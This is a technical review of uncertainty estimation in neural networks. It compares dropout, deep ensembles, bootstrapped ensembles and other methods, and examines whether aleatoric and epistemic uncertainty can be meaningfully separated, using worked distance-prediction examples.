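Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting, and developers normally disable it afterwards. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on. They run the same input through the network many times, each time with different units switched off, and take the variance of the outputs as model uncertainty. They add a constant noise variance to this. The method needs no extra training and works with networks that already use dropout.

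Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout is equivalent to fitting an approximate posterior for a particular Bayesian model, a deep Gaussian process. They also trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and used them to predict values well beyond the data. Standard dropout predicted an absurd value with high confidence. Repeated random passes with dropout left on also gave an absurd value, but with a large uncertainty.

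The size of that uncertainty depends heavily on the dropout rate. Suppose the final prediction of 30 m is the sum of ten units that contribute 3 m each. If dropout switches off each unit with probability 0.1 and scales up the others to keep the average at 30, the variance is

10 × 3² × 0.1/0.9 = 10,

or a standard deviation of 3.2 m. That figure is the same after eight training examples or eight million, unless training changes the contributions themselves. In an experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, dropout's variance hardly moved when the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, going from 0.009 to 0.008. The actual variance between networks trained on fresh samples fell from 0.041 to 0.013.

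In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) raise a similar doubt about the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. A sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, but developers often set the dropout rate without using the data. It may be more natural to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share most of their parameters. The spread of its predictions does not correspond cleanly to the uncertainty from either the finite sample or the randomness of training.

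### Ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed training several separate networks, five by default, with the mean-and-variance loss. All of them learn from the full training set, but each has its own random starting parameters and its own order of examples. For a new input, the average of the predicted means is the prediction, and the law of total variance adds the estimates of data uncertainty and model uncertainty:

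total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means.

Suppose the networks read the signal exactly, so all the noise is in the measured distances. For a familiar scene, the five networks predict 29, 29.5, 30, 30.5 and 31 m, each with a noise variance of 4. The average prediction is 30 m. The squared differences from it are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.5. For an unfamiliar scene, the networks predict 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38 m. The average is still 30 m, but the squared differences average 32.

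| Scene | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Total variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 30 ± 4.2 m |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 32 | 36 | 30 ± 11.8 m |

A driver who saw only the average would see 30 m in both scenes. The intervals come from approximating the combined distribution as a single bell curve, a simplification that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also make.

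Five networks give only a rough estimate of how much predictions vary between networks. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the variance calculated from five of them (dividing by four instead of five to correct for the small sample) can easily be anywhere from about an eighth to nearly three times the true value. This hardly affects the interval in the familiar scene, where noise dominates, but it makes the ±11.8 m very uncertain.

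An ensemble's uncertainty estimate needs the variances its networks predict as well as the disagreement between the networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on 20 points from the curve y = x³ with added noise. Networks trained with squared error, with disagreement as the only measure of uncertainty, did worse than networks that also predicted a variance. Combining several variance-predicting networks helped most far from the training data.

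All members of an ensemble train on the same examples, so their disagreement reflects training randomness but not the effect of the finite sample. The usual formula also overstates the contribution of training randomness, because it uses the variance of a single network although the prediction is an average. Suppose an ensemble has five members and the two sources each contribute 0.5 to the variance of a single network. The formula gives a model uncertainty of 0.5, and the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, so the two errors almost cancel. If training randomness contributes only 0.1, the formula gives 0.1, but the actual variance is 0.5 + 0.1/5 = 0.52.

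### Bootstrapped ensembles

Statisticians usually estimate the effect of a finite sample with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing examples at random, with replacement, from the existing sample. A draw as large as the original contains on average only 63% of its distinct examples, so a network trained on it learns from less information. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and in Sluijterman and colleagues' simulations it often raised the prediction error by about 20%.

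Sluijterman and colleagues avoid this loss by leaving the original ensemble as it is and retraining copies of its members:

1. Train each member on the full data, and save a copy when 70% of the training is complete.
2. Use the finished member's own mean and variance to simulate a new target for every training example.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training with the simulated targets.
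4. Take the average squared difference between the original and retrained predictions as the finite-sample variance.

Starting from a partly trained copy keeps the retrained network close to the original solution, so most of the difference between the two networks comes from the new targets. The variance of the average prediction is the finite-sample variance plus the training variance divided by the number of networks. The procedure adds about 30% to the training compute.

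Sluijterman and colleagues tested the method on data simulated from known functions based on eight real datasets. At individual inputs, the coverage of its 80% confidence intervals was closer to 80% than that of intervals from ordinary ensembles on seven of the datasets, and the coverage of its prediction intervals was closer on six. They separately compared the sum of the method's two variance estimates with the variance of networks trained on fresh targets. The sum was within 5% of that variance on three of four datasets and 22% too high on the fourth.

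The retrained networks inherit any error in the function that generated their targets. If the original members all smooth over a bend, the simulated targets follow the smoothed curve. At some inputs in the Boston housing simulation, Sluijterman and colleagues found a large bias that their method did not detect, and warn that coverage there can be very low.

### Estimates from a single network

Distance-based methods measure how far a new input is from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the density of training examples near the input in the network's feature space. This density is low for an unfamiliar input and rises once similar examples are added to the training set. In *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) train a set of varied functions to return zero on all the training examples. If the functions return values far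 from zero for a new input, it is probably unlike the training examples.

These methods respond to unfamiliar inputs but do not measure the other four sources. Their scores are not in square metres, so they cannot simply be added to a noise variance of 4 square metres. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz leave open how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty.

Other networks, such as those used in evidential regression, learn to output their own model uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that regularisation strength largely determines this uncertainty, so it is meaningful only for comparing one input with another. In their own tests, evidential regression also estimated the noise poorly at every sample size.

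Another approach trains a second model to predict the first model's errors on held-out data. Subtracting the estimated noise from the predicted error gives an estimate of the whole gap between f̂ and f, including bias. Jiménez and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods based on spread, but the approach requires a separate noise estimate and enough held-out errors from similar inputs.

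The table summarises which sources contribute to each estimate.

| Method | Finite sample | Training randomness | Narrow class or bias | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | yes | no | no | if plausible functions diverge |
| Dropout | unreliably | unreliably | no | sometimes |
| Ensemble | no | yes | no | if members diverge |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | yes | yes | no | if members diverge |
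| Distance-based | no | no | no | yes |
| Evidential regression | unreliably | unreliably | no | unreliably |
| Error prediction | in the total | in the total | in the total | only if held-out data cover them |

### How shared errors come to look like noise

Jiménez and colleagues argue that common estimates of model uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete", partly because each method omits some of the variance. Ensembles, for example, omit the variance that comes from having a finite sample. They also argue that bias makes both estimates wrong, because it is left out of model uncertainty and counted as data uncertainty instead.

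The members of an ensemble have the same architecture, training data and regularisation, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When they do, their agreement makes model uncertainty look smaller than it is. The mean-and-variance loss, however, depends on the whole error, f(x) − f̂(x) plus the noise.

Squaring the error gives the squared gap, the squared noise and twice their product. If the noise averages zero and f̂ is fixed, the product averages zero too. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, so

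learned variance = true noise variance + [f(x) − f̂(x)]².

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derived this result, and Jiménez and colleagues build on it.

Suppose the true distance is 33 m in the earlier example, where five networks predict 29 to 31 m. Their errors are 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2 m, and the squares of these errors average 9.5. The true noise variance is 4, so the learned noise variance averages 4 + 9.5 = 13.5, while the reported model uncertainty stays at 0.5. The developers would conclude that nearly all the uncertainty is noise and that improving the model would achieve little, even though the squared error of the average prediction is 9.

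Despite this mistake, the prediction interval still contains about 98% of new measurements, because its total variance of 14 gives a range of 30 ± 7.3 m. A confidence interval based on the disagreement alone, 30 ± 1.4 m, does not contain the true distance. Shared bias therefore does most harm when someone wants to know the true function value or the source of the uncertainty. It is also dangerous where the training data do not reveal it, because the learned variance can only reflect errors that occurred during training.

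The equation is limited because it treats f̂ as fixed before the noise appears, whereas a network fits some of the noise in its training targets. This makes its training errors too small. For a straight line fitted to eight examples with a true noise variance of 4, the average squared training error is 4 × 6/8 = 3. A learned variance can therefore be too large because of bias or too small because of overfitting. Held-out data remove the effect of overfitting but not the bias.

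Zhang and colleagues propose a partial correction that estimates the noise in each training target separately and requires the estimates to average zero. This removes error that is constant across inputs. If the network is 3 m too low everywhere, the correction removes all 9 m² of inflation, but if it is 3 m too low at half the inputs and 3 m too high at the others, the correction removes nothing. Ordinary training already tends to eliminate constant errors, so the correction probably helps most on separate segments of the data, which is how Zhang and colleagues apply it when the noise varies.

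### The synthetic demonstration

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate their argument with a curve that they know exactly:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴.

To the left of x = 0.4, the curve oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise. To the right, the curve is smooth but the data are noisy. A good method should produce estimates of high model uncertainty on the left and high data uncertainty on the right.

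An ensemble of ten networks did not do this. On the left, it smoothed over the oscillations and estimated substantial noise where there was almost none, and its members' predictions differed little. With more training data, the predictions became more similar, even where they were still wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues measured how much networks actually vary by drawing 20 new datasets and training ten networks on each. With 100 training examples, the average variance was 0.041, of which the ensemble captured 0.007. With 500 examples, the average variance was 0.013, of which it captured 0.004. The ensemble's average bias was 0.147 with 100 examples and 0.100 with 500. Even when squared, these biases are larger than the ensemble's estimates of model uncertainty.

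Only about 18 of every 100 examples fall to the left of 0.4, where the curve completes between seven and eight oscillations. No method could recover the curve from so few points without knowing the formula, so the ensemble's wrong predictions there are understandable. Its confidence is still unjustified, because many different curves fit those points and a complete measure of model uncertainty would therefore be large. All ten networks settled on similar smooth curves because such networks learn smooth curves first.

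### How much the omissions matter

Jain and Bates defend ensembles by arguing that they measure the larger part of the variance, which comes from randomness in training rather than from the finite sample. To separate the two parts, they randomly reweighted the training examples to imitate new samples and trained an ensemble on each reweighted set. In four classification tasks involving photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the finite-sample part was only 21–55% as large as the part from training randomness. An ordinary ensemble recovered 83–94% of the training-randomness part and ranked the test cases similarly.

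Sluijterman and colleagues found the opposite in a regression simulation based on protein data, where the finite sample contributed more than training randomness until there were about 5,000 examples. Dataset size alone does not explain the difference, since training randomness also dominated in the skin-lesion task, which had only 900 training images. The studies also used different measures of uncertainty, and Sluijterman and colleagues' networks were much smaller, but it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

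Jiménez and colleagues' own results on New York taxi journeys are closer to Jain and Bates's. The networks predicted the logarithm of each journey's duration from about 12,000 training examples. Across many disjoint training sets, the variance between networks averaged 0.0129, and training randomness accounted for 0.0096 of this. The ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, about a third below the total.

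The usual reply about bias from a limited model class is that neural networks are flexible enough to make it negligible, as both Huang and colleagues and Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz say. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) makes the related point that the members of an ensemble converge as data accumulate, which is often desirable because the network can represent so many functions. Jiménez and colleagues accept that a large network can represent the right function, but answer that regularisation may still keep training from finding it, as happened with the oscillating curve. Jain and Bates do not settle this, because their theorems assume that the model class contains the truth, which they admit is doubtful for deep networks.

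The size of the bias in practice is harder to establish. On the taxi data, the ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, compared with 0.1218 for benchmark networks trained on all 1.2 million journeys. By this measure, bias barely inflated the noise estimate overall, although Jiménez and colleagues found larger discrepancies among the journeys with the most bias. The benchmark networks were of the same kind as the ensemble's, so both figures would include any bias that persists with the full dataset. The strongest evidence of severe distortion therefore comes from a curve chosen to be difficult.

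Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of model uncertainty as lower bounds, which suits ensembles but not every method. On the taxi data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a variance of 0.1148, about nine times the variance between networks. But the sampler drew only 70 parameter settings during training, so it may not have reached the posterior.

Ensembles remain useful despite these omissions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that they matched or beat dropout on standard benchmarks. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles came closer to the predictions of near-exact Bayesian sampling than standard variational inference did, a common approximation that needs less computation than such sampling. One likely reason is that the members reach several separate solutions, although *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) notes that they give no measure of the uncertainty around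 each one. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) still describes ensembles as state of the art in many tasks. The main practical objection is the amount of computation they need, which Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, rate as high for both training and prediction. Dropout adds almost no computation to training, but it also requires many passes for each prediction.

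Real ensembles may behave less well on unfamiliar scenes than the one in the distance example. Five networks trained without images of fog, for instance, may all mistake it for open road and so show little disagreement. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) tested whether members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones when the individual networks are equally uncertain about both. Disagreement did not separate the two kinds of input as it should if it measured model uncertainty, and the paper advises caution in using ensembles to distinguish model uncertainty from data uncertainty.

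Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for shared bias directly, using held-out data or expert knowledge. If the networks underestimate the distance to some kind of obstacle by 3 m, their average error over 100 held-out obstacles of that kind will be close to 3 m. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 m would shift that average by only about 0.2 m. The check works when the errors within a group have the same sign and the held-out distances are unbiased. On a curve that oscillates like the synthetic one, positive and negative errors would cancel unless the groups were narrower than the oscillations.

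## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

An ensemble estimates data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately, but these estimates can be wrong because the learned variance treats bias shared by the ensemble's members as noise. A better method might fix that. A more basic objection is that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the features, the model class and the definitions used, so there may be no single correct division.

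### The standard claim

Researchers usually treat the total uncertainty of a prediction as the sum of data uncertainty and model uncertainty. They assume that data uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that more training examples don't lower it, and that model uncertainty is reducible and shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

The law of total variance is one version of this sum. For the unfamiliar scene, where five networks predicted distances from 22 to 38 m, it gave 4 + 32 = 36. Another version uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. For a set of plausible models,

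entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models' predictions + mutual information.

Researchers usually treat the average entropy as data uncertainty and the mutual information as model uncertainty. The mutual information is zero when all the models predict the same probabilities, and it rises as they disagree. It also equals the expected information gained about which model is right from observing the outcome.

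The two versions can give different answers. Suppose the models' predicted distances follow a bell curve with variance V, and the noise has variance N. The mutual information is then

½ log₂(1 + V/N).

When V = 32 and N = 4, the entropy-based model uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Raising N to 16 halves it to 0.79 bits, although the models disagree exactly as much as before. The variance-based model uncertainty stays at 32. Entropy is also awkward for continuous quantities because it depends on the units. For distances in metres, the entropy-based "data uncertainty" is negative when the noise has a standard deviation below 0.24 m.

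### The experiment with growing training sets

Kendall and Gal provided early support for the standard claim. They trained networks to estimate depth from photographs, using a quarter, half or all of the 400 training images in the Make3D dataset. They estimated model uncertainty with dropout and data uncertainty with a learned variance. They also tested two of the networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes unlike the training images.

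| Training images | Test images | Typical error (root mean square) | Data uncertainty (variance) | Model uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter | Indoor | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All | Indoor | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

In Kendall and Gal's experiments, model uncertainty fell by nearly two-thirds as the training set grew, while data uncertainty hardly changed. On unfamiliar indoor scenes, model uncertainty rose but data uncertainty did not. They concluded that more data cannot eliminate data uncertainty, and that only model uncertainty reveals unfamiliar inputs.

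Other results in the same paper fit less well. For networks trained to label the parts of street scenes rather than estimate depth, testing on indoor scenes more than doubled the measure of data uncertainty, from 0.111 to 0.264. Model uncertainty on the indoor scenes was no lower with the full training set than with a quarter of it. In the depth results, the two variances also add up to only 3.3 with all the training images, while the mean squared error was about 15. The comparison is rough because Kendall and Gal trained with a version of the loss based on absolute errors, but if the two variances captured all the uncertainty, their sum should be closer to the mean squared error.

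Kendall and Gal also found that the two kinds of uncertainty ranked the pixels in much the same order when each was modelled alone. They suggested that each estimate tends to compensate when the other is missing.

### Noise that new information removes

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the problem with "irreducible" using two classes that overlap when the learner has only one feature. In the overlap, even the ideal model can't be certain of the class. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely and removes the uncertainty. In the distance example, plugging in the sensor also reduces the noise variance, from 13 to 4.

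They add that extra features generally increase epistemic uncertainty because the model becomes harder to fit, but a feature that removes enough noise can reduce it. With eight training examples and no sensor, the learned average distance has a variance of 13/8, or about 1.6. With the sensor, the network also has to learn a slope, but the noise is smaller, so the variance averages about 1.0 across signals. A useless feature would have raised the variance to about 3.3.

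ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a chatbot, whose input is the conversation so far. If a user asks when the train leaves without naming the station, no amount of training would settle the answer from that message alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which station, and then the uncertainty looks epistemic. The argument that a new feature creates a new prediction problem is less convincing here, because the input is still a piece of text.

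A car can do something similar by reading its sensor again. With sensor noise of 0.75, the best prediction from one reading has a variance of 5.8. Averaging two readings lowers the variance to 5.0, and averaging four lowers it to about 4.5.

The chatbot example adapts a 2009 argument by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote about structural safety. They call uncertainty epistemic while the modeller still intends to reduce it and aleatoric once the modeller stops trying. They argue that the labels reflect this choice and have clear meaning only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that the distinction depends on the setting, which they define as the possible inputs and outputs, the class of models and the process that generates the data.

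Data uncertainty depends on which features the developers choose, but once they have fixed the features, the noise variance is a fact about the world. Even when the estimated data uncertainty is large, different features might still improve the prediction.

### Two opposite hypotheses

Another difficulty arises even when the features are fixed. Suppose a learner must predict a yes-or-no outcome and has ruled out all but two hypotheses, one that the answer is always yes and one that it is always no. It assigns them equal probability. The answer is certain under each hypothesis, so the average entropy is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. By this measure, the learner has the highest possible model uncertainty, even though it has ruled out every other hypothesis.

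Wimmer and colleagues (2023) proposed axioms that lead to the opposite conclusion, as the ICLR Blogposts article explains. The axioms require epistemic uncertainty to decrease as the set of plausible models shrinks, so it should be close to zero here, where only two models remain. It should be greatest under complete ignorance, when every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, but the mutual information in that case is only 0.28 bits.

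Variance behaves like mutual information here. It is 400 m² if the only plausible distances are 10 m and 50 m, with equal probability, but about 133 m² if every distance between them is equally plausible.

Mutual information and the size of the set of plausible models measure different things. When two opposite hypotheses remain, one observation shows which is correct, and the mutual information of 1 bit is exactly the information gained from that observation. Mutual information suits a developer choosing which example to label next. The size of the set of plausible models better reflects how much the learner has already ruled out. A third family of methods measures how many training examples lie near the input, a number that can vary in this case.

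### A model class that is too narrow

Suppose the true distance follows a curve as the signal changes, and the best straight line is 3 m too low at some signal value. A developer who fits only straight lines will keep that error no matter how much data they collect. Is this error data uncertainty or model uncertainty?

If "irreducible" means that more data would not help, the squared error of 9 m² is grouped with the noise, for a total of 13 m². Some axiomatic approaches imply this grouping, because they require all epistemic uncertainty to vanish as the sample grows without limit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman instead count the error as epistemic, since a more flexible model would remove it. They distinguish the best possible predictor, the best predictor in the model class and the predictor that training produces. They treat the gap between the first two and the gap between the last two as epistemic,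 but only the gap between the first two comes from the choice of class.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that this gap is very hard to estimate, because doing so would require weighing many candidate model classes, which they consider impractical. For deep networks, they assume the gap is negligible. Kendall and Gal's experiment cannot test that assumption, because an error that stays the same as the training set grows appears in the table as data uncertainty, whether it comes from noise or from the network.

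### Why the parts interact

The two variances in the law of total variance add up to the total, but they are not independent of each other. In the distance example, the model uncertainty is the variance of the learned line, which is proportional to the noise variance because noisier measurements determine the line less precisely. Correct estimates of the two will therefore often rise and fall together.

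Model uncertainty also affects how well the noise can be estimated. With eight examples and a true noise variance of 4, the usual estimate of that variance can easily fall anywhere from 0.8 to 9.6. To allow for this, a 95% prediction interval has to use a multiplier of 2.45 standard deviations instead of 1.96. The extra width comes from uncertainty about the noise, so it is neither purely data uncertainty nor purely model uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues similarly argue that in linear models the two sources combine non-linearly in the prediction interval, so its width cannot be split into a sum.

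### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers need to distinguish more quantities than these two terms can cover: how uncertain the model is, how much more data would reduce that uncertainty, how accurate the model is, and how widely the real data scatter. They propose deriving each quantity from a decision and its loss, which measures how bad each possible mistake would be.

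Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predicted distribution. If the action is to predict a single number and the loss is squared error, the uncertainty equals the variance. If the action is to report a distribution and the loss is the negative log of the probability it assigned to the outcome, the uncertainty equals the entropy. On this view, variance and entropy suit different decisions, and neither is the correct measure in general.

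Other decisions lead to other measures of uncertainty. Suppose a car incurs a loss of 9 units for each metre it overestimates the distance and 1 unit for each metre it underestimates it. The expected loss is lowest when the car reports a distance that has a 10% chance of being too long. For a bell curve centered on 30 m, that distance is 27.3 m in the familiar scene, where the total variance is 4.5, and 22.3 m in the unfamiliar scene, where it is 36. The expected losses are 3.7 and 10.5 units.

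The reducible part of this uncertainty is the amount it is expected to fall when new data arrive, which depends on how the developers collect the data. With eight training examples, the learned distance at a signal of 3 has a variance of 2.5. Another eight examples from the same mix of signals would reduce it to about 1.25, but eight taken at a signal of exactly 3 would reduce it to about 0.4. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the irreducible part as what remains after infinite data, but they give it little importance because nobody has infinite data. They recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of data would reduce the uncertainty.

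They argue that the terms of the entropy decomposition only estimate these quantities. They tested simple models that allow exact calculation and eventually learn the truth. With few observations, the mutual information could still be far from the actual long-run fall in entropy. They conclude that a model's own uncertainty cannot establish whether to trust the model, which requires testing it against outside data.

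Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, also begin with a loss and show that many published measures of the two uncertainties follow from the same decomposition once the loss is chosen. An additional term measures how far the average model is from the truth, but it cannot be calculated from the model alone. Both papers make the choice of measure less arbitrary, but neither provides a way to detect a network's bias from the network itself.

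The ICLR Blogposts article supports keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for rough communication but recommends that researchers specify which source of uncertainty they mean and which task they want to solve. It cites a list of eleven sources of uncertainty in language processing, none of which fits cleanly into just one of the two categories. Naming the source also helps in the distance example, where "sensor noise" or "too few examples at high signals" is more informative to a developer than either term.

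### How far the estimates overlap

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods, including ensembles and dropout. They compared how the resulting estimates of data and model uncertainty ranked images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlations between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images, eleven of the twelve correlations were at least 0.93.

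Some overlap is unavoidable, because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous training images, so models also know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's own uncertainty and a distance-based score that detected corrupted images and was unrelated to disagreement among human labellers. However, they had trained the distance-based score on the same kind and degree of corruption as in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became stronger.

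The benchmark has no direct measure of true model uncertainty and relies partly on whether a method can recognise altered images. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation for regression in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the features of 13 real datasets but generated the targets from random functions with known noise. Because they knew how they had generated the functions, they could calculate which ones remained plausible after each training sample, and from those the correct uncertainties.

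They used several definitions of model uncertainty. The simplest is the variance of the plausible functions. Their preferred one also includes the error of the network in use:

variance of the plausible functions + (network's prediction − their mean)².

If the plausible functions average 33 m with a variance of 0.5 m² and the network predicts 30 m, their mean squared difference from the prediction is 0.5 + (33 − 30)² = 9.5 m². This total therefore includes error caused by a narrow model class.

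Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the true data uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86, and the correlation with model uncertainty, under the preferred definition, ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than the definition that includes the network's own error. This fits the earlier evidence that measures of spread don't capture bias.

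The true data and model uncertainties were correlated, at 0.42 when model uncertainty was defined as variance alone. The table shows how much more strongly some methods' estimates of the two were correlated than the true values.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, using variance alone | Excess, including the network's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
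| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost-NIG) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

By the simpler definition, the ensemble's estimates overlapped slightly less than they should. The boosted trees' two uncertainty estimates ranked every input in the same order. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that excess overlap is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, at least when model uncertainty is defined as variance. The type of task probably explains part of the difference. A regression network can have separate outputs for its mean and variance, but an image classifier derives both uncertainties from one set of probabilities.

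Little overlap does not guarantee good estimates, and the methods with the least excess overlap were not generally the most accurate. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the estimates, so variance estimates that are ten times too small can still rank every input correctly but would produce prediction intervals that are far too narrow.

Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether recognising unfamiliar inputs is a fair substitute for measuring model uncertainty. They trained the methods on white wines and used the methods' uncertainty estimates to pick out red ones. When they included all the wines, the ranking of methods closely matched the ranking by how well each tracked true uncertainty. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed. Ensembles did best, with a score of 0.67 where 0.5 is chance, while the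 two methods that had tracked true uncertainty most closely fell to about 0.54.

### Limits of the entropy decomposition

In classification, the estimates of data and model uncertainty overlap partly because of how they are calculated. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two estimates.

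Suppose five networks choose between two classes. If each is completely certain, their average entropy, which estimates data uncertainty, is zero. The networks can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the mutual information, which estimates model uncertainty, must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. It can fall between 0 and 0.72 bits only if at least one network is unsure, which also raises the estimate of data uncertainty. If four networks are certain of one class and the fifth gives it a probability of 90%, the estimated data uncertainty is 0.09 bits and the estimated model uncertainty is 0.05 bits. All of this uncertainty comes from the fifth network's different prediction, but the formula attributes most of it to the data.

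With N networks, the impossible combinations all lie where the average entropy is at most 1/N bits, which is 0.2 bits for five networks. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as independent in this range. They proved the exact shape of the boundary for two classes, and simulations support it for more than two. The limits apply only to the entropy decomposition. The variance decomposition has no such limits because, in regression, five networks can predict any five distances with any noise variance.

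This matters more as networks grow, because larger networks tend to be more confident and so produce more predictions with low entropy. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. The estimates of data and model uncertainty both fell as the networks grew, but model uncertainty fell faster and made up only about 20% of the total in the largest network. Using more networks in the ensemble increased model uncertainty's share.

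Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that model uncertainty can nearly vanish in large networks even when training data are scarce. Kirsch (2025) suggested that a large network may act like an average of many smaller ones. Averaging reduces the variation caused by random training but not the error from having a finite sample, so the large networks in an ensemble could make nearly the same predictions and still be wrong.

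Some of the decline may be justified. The larger networks in Christensen and colleagues' experiments were more accurate and better at recognising unfamiliar images, so their uncertainty may really have been lower. Fellaji and Pennerath describe the worrying case, in which the estimate shrinks even though the training data do not determine the answer.

### Training the estimates on separate signals

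It is impossible to tell from a single prediction where its uncertainty comes from. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly and found it fair predicts heads with a probability of 50%, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin. Tomov and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that no formula that uses only the predictive distribution can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The individual predictions of an ensemble's members contain somewhat more information than their average.

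Some designs from 2026 train on additional information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) classifies texts through intermediate concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Disagreement among several output layers measures model uncertainty. A separate output learns data uncertainty from how often human annotators disagreed. On restaurant reviews, this output correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.74, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. On a dataset with 28 emotions, its correlation was only 0.18.

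Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, directly train an estimate of each kind of uncertainty. One output learns the size of the model's errors, and the other learns the ambiguity of the labels. The two outputs share no adjustable parameters, so training one does not change the other. Across five text datasets, the rank correlation between the two outputs was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods.

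A penalty that directly discourages correlation between the two estimates produced part of this result. Without it, their correlation on one dataset was still low, between 0.12 and 0.23. How well each estimate tracks what it should measure is more informative. The ambiguity estimate correlated at 0.42 to 0.74 with label ambiguity, well above the standard methods on every dataset. The model uncertainty estimate improved less, correlating at 0.33 to 0.38 with actual errors, compared with 0.22 to 0.31 for the standard methods.

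A model's errors are an imperfect training signal for model uncertainty because ambiguity in the data also causes errors. If 60% of annotators call a review positive, a perfect model predicts 0.6, but its prediction differs from an individual label by 0.48 on average. An output trained to predict errors will therefore tend to reflect some ambiguity as well as model uncertainty.

These designs show that the estimates can overlap less than they usually do if someone supplies information about the noise. In the distance example, repeated measurements of the same obstacle could supply this information, as the annotators do. The variance of those measurements would show how much scatter comes from the measuring instrument. But if obstacles with the same signal stand at different distances, the repeats would miss that part of the noise, so the developers would also need to measure several obstacles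 with the same signal.

### What the distinction can still be used for

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is most useful for deciding what data to collect. One common method labels the examples with the highest mutual information. In experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, this produced better models than labelling those with the highest total entropy, even though mutual information was the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that the method works because mutual information approximates how much the model will learn from the next label.

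The distinction also matters when a system can delay a decision, refuse to make one or ask for more information, because the source of uncertainty can help to determine the right response. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source may be irrelevant when a system has to act at once. To use the distinction, developers need to specify which features and models they are holding fixed. For example, someone can test the claim that uncertainty is irreducible with a particular sensor by adding another sensor or repeating a reading.

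A prediction interval does not require separating the two kinds of uncertainty, since its width depends on their total. In the earlier example of shared bias, the interval was wide enough even though the ensemble's noise estimate included most of its own error.

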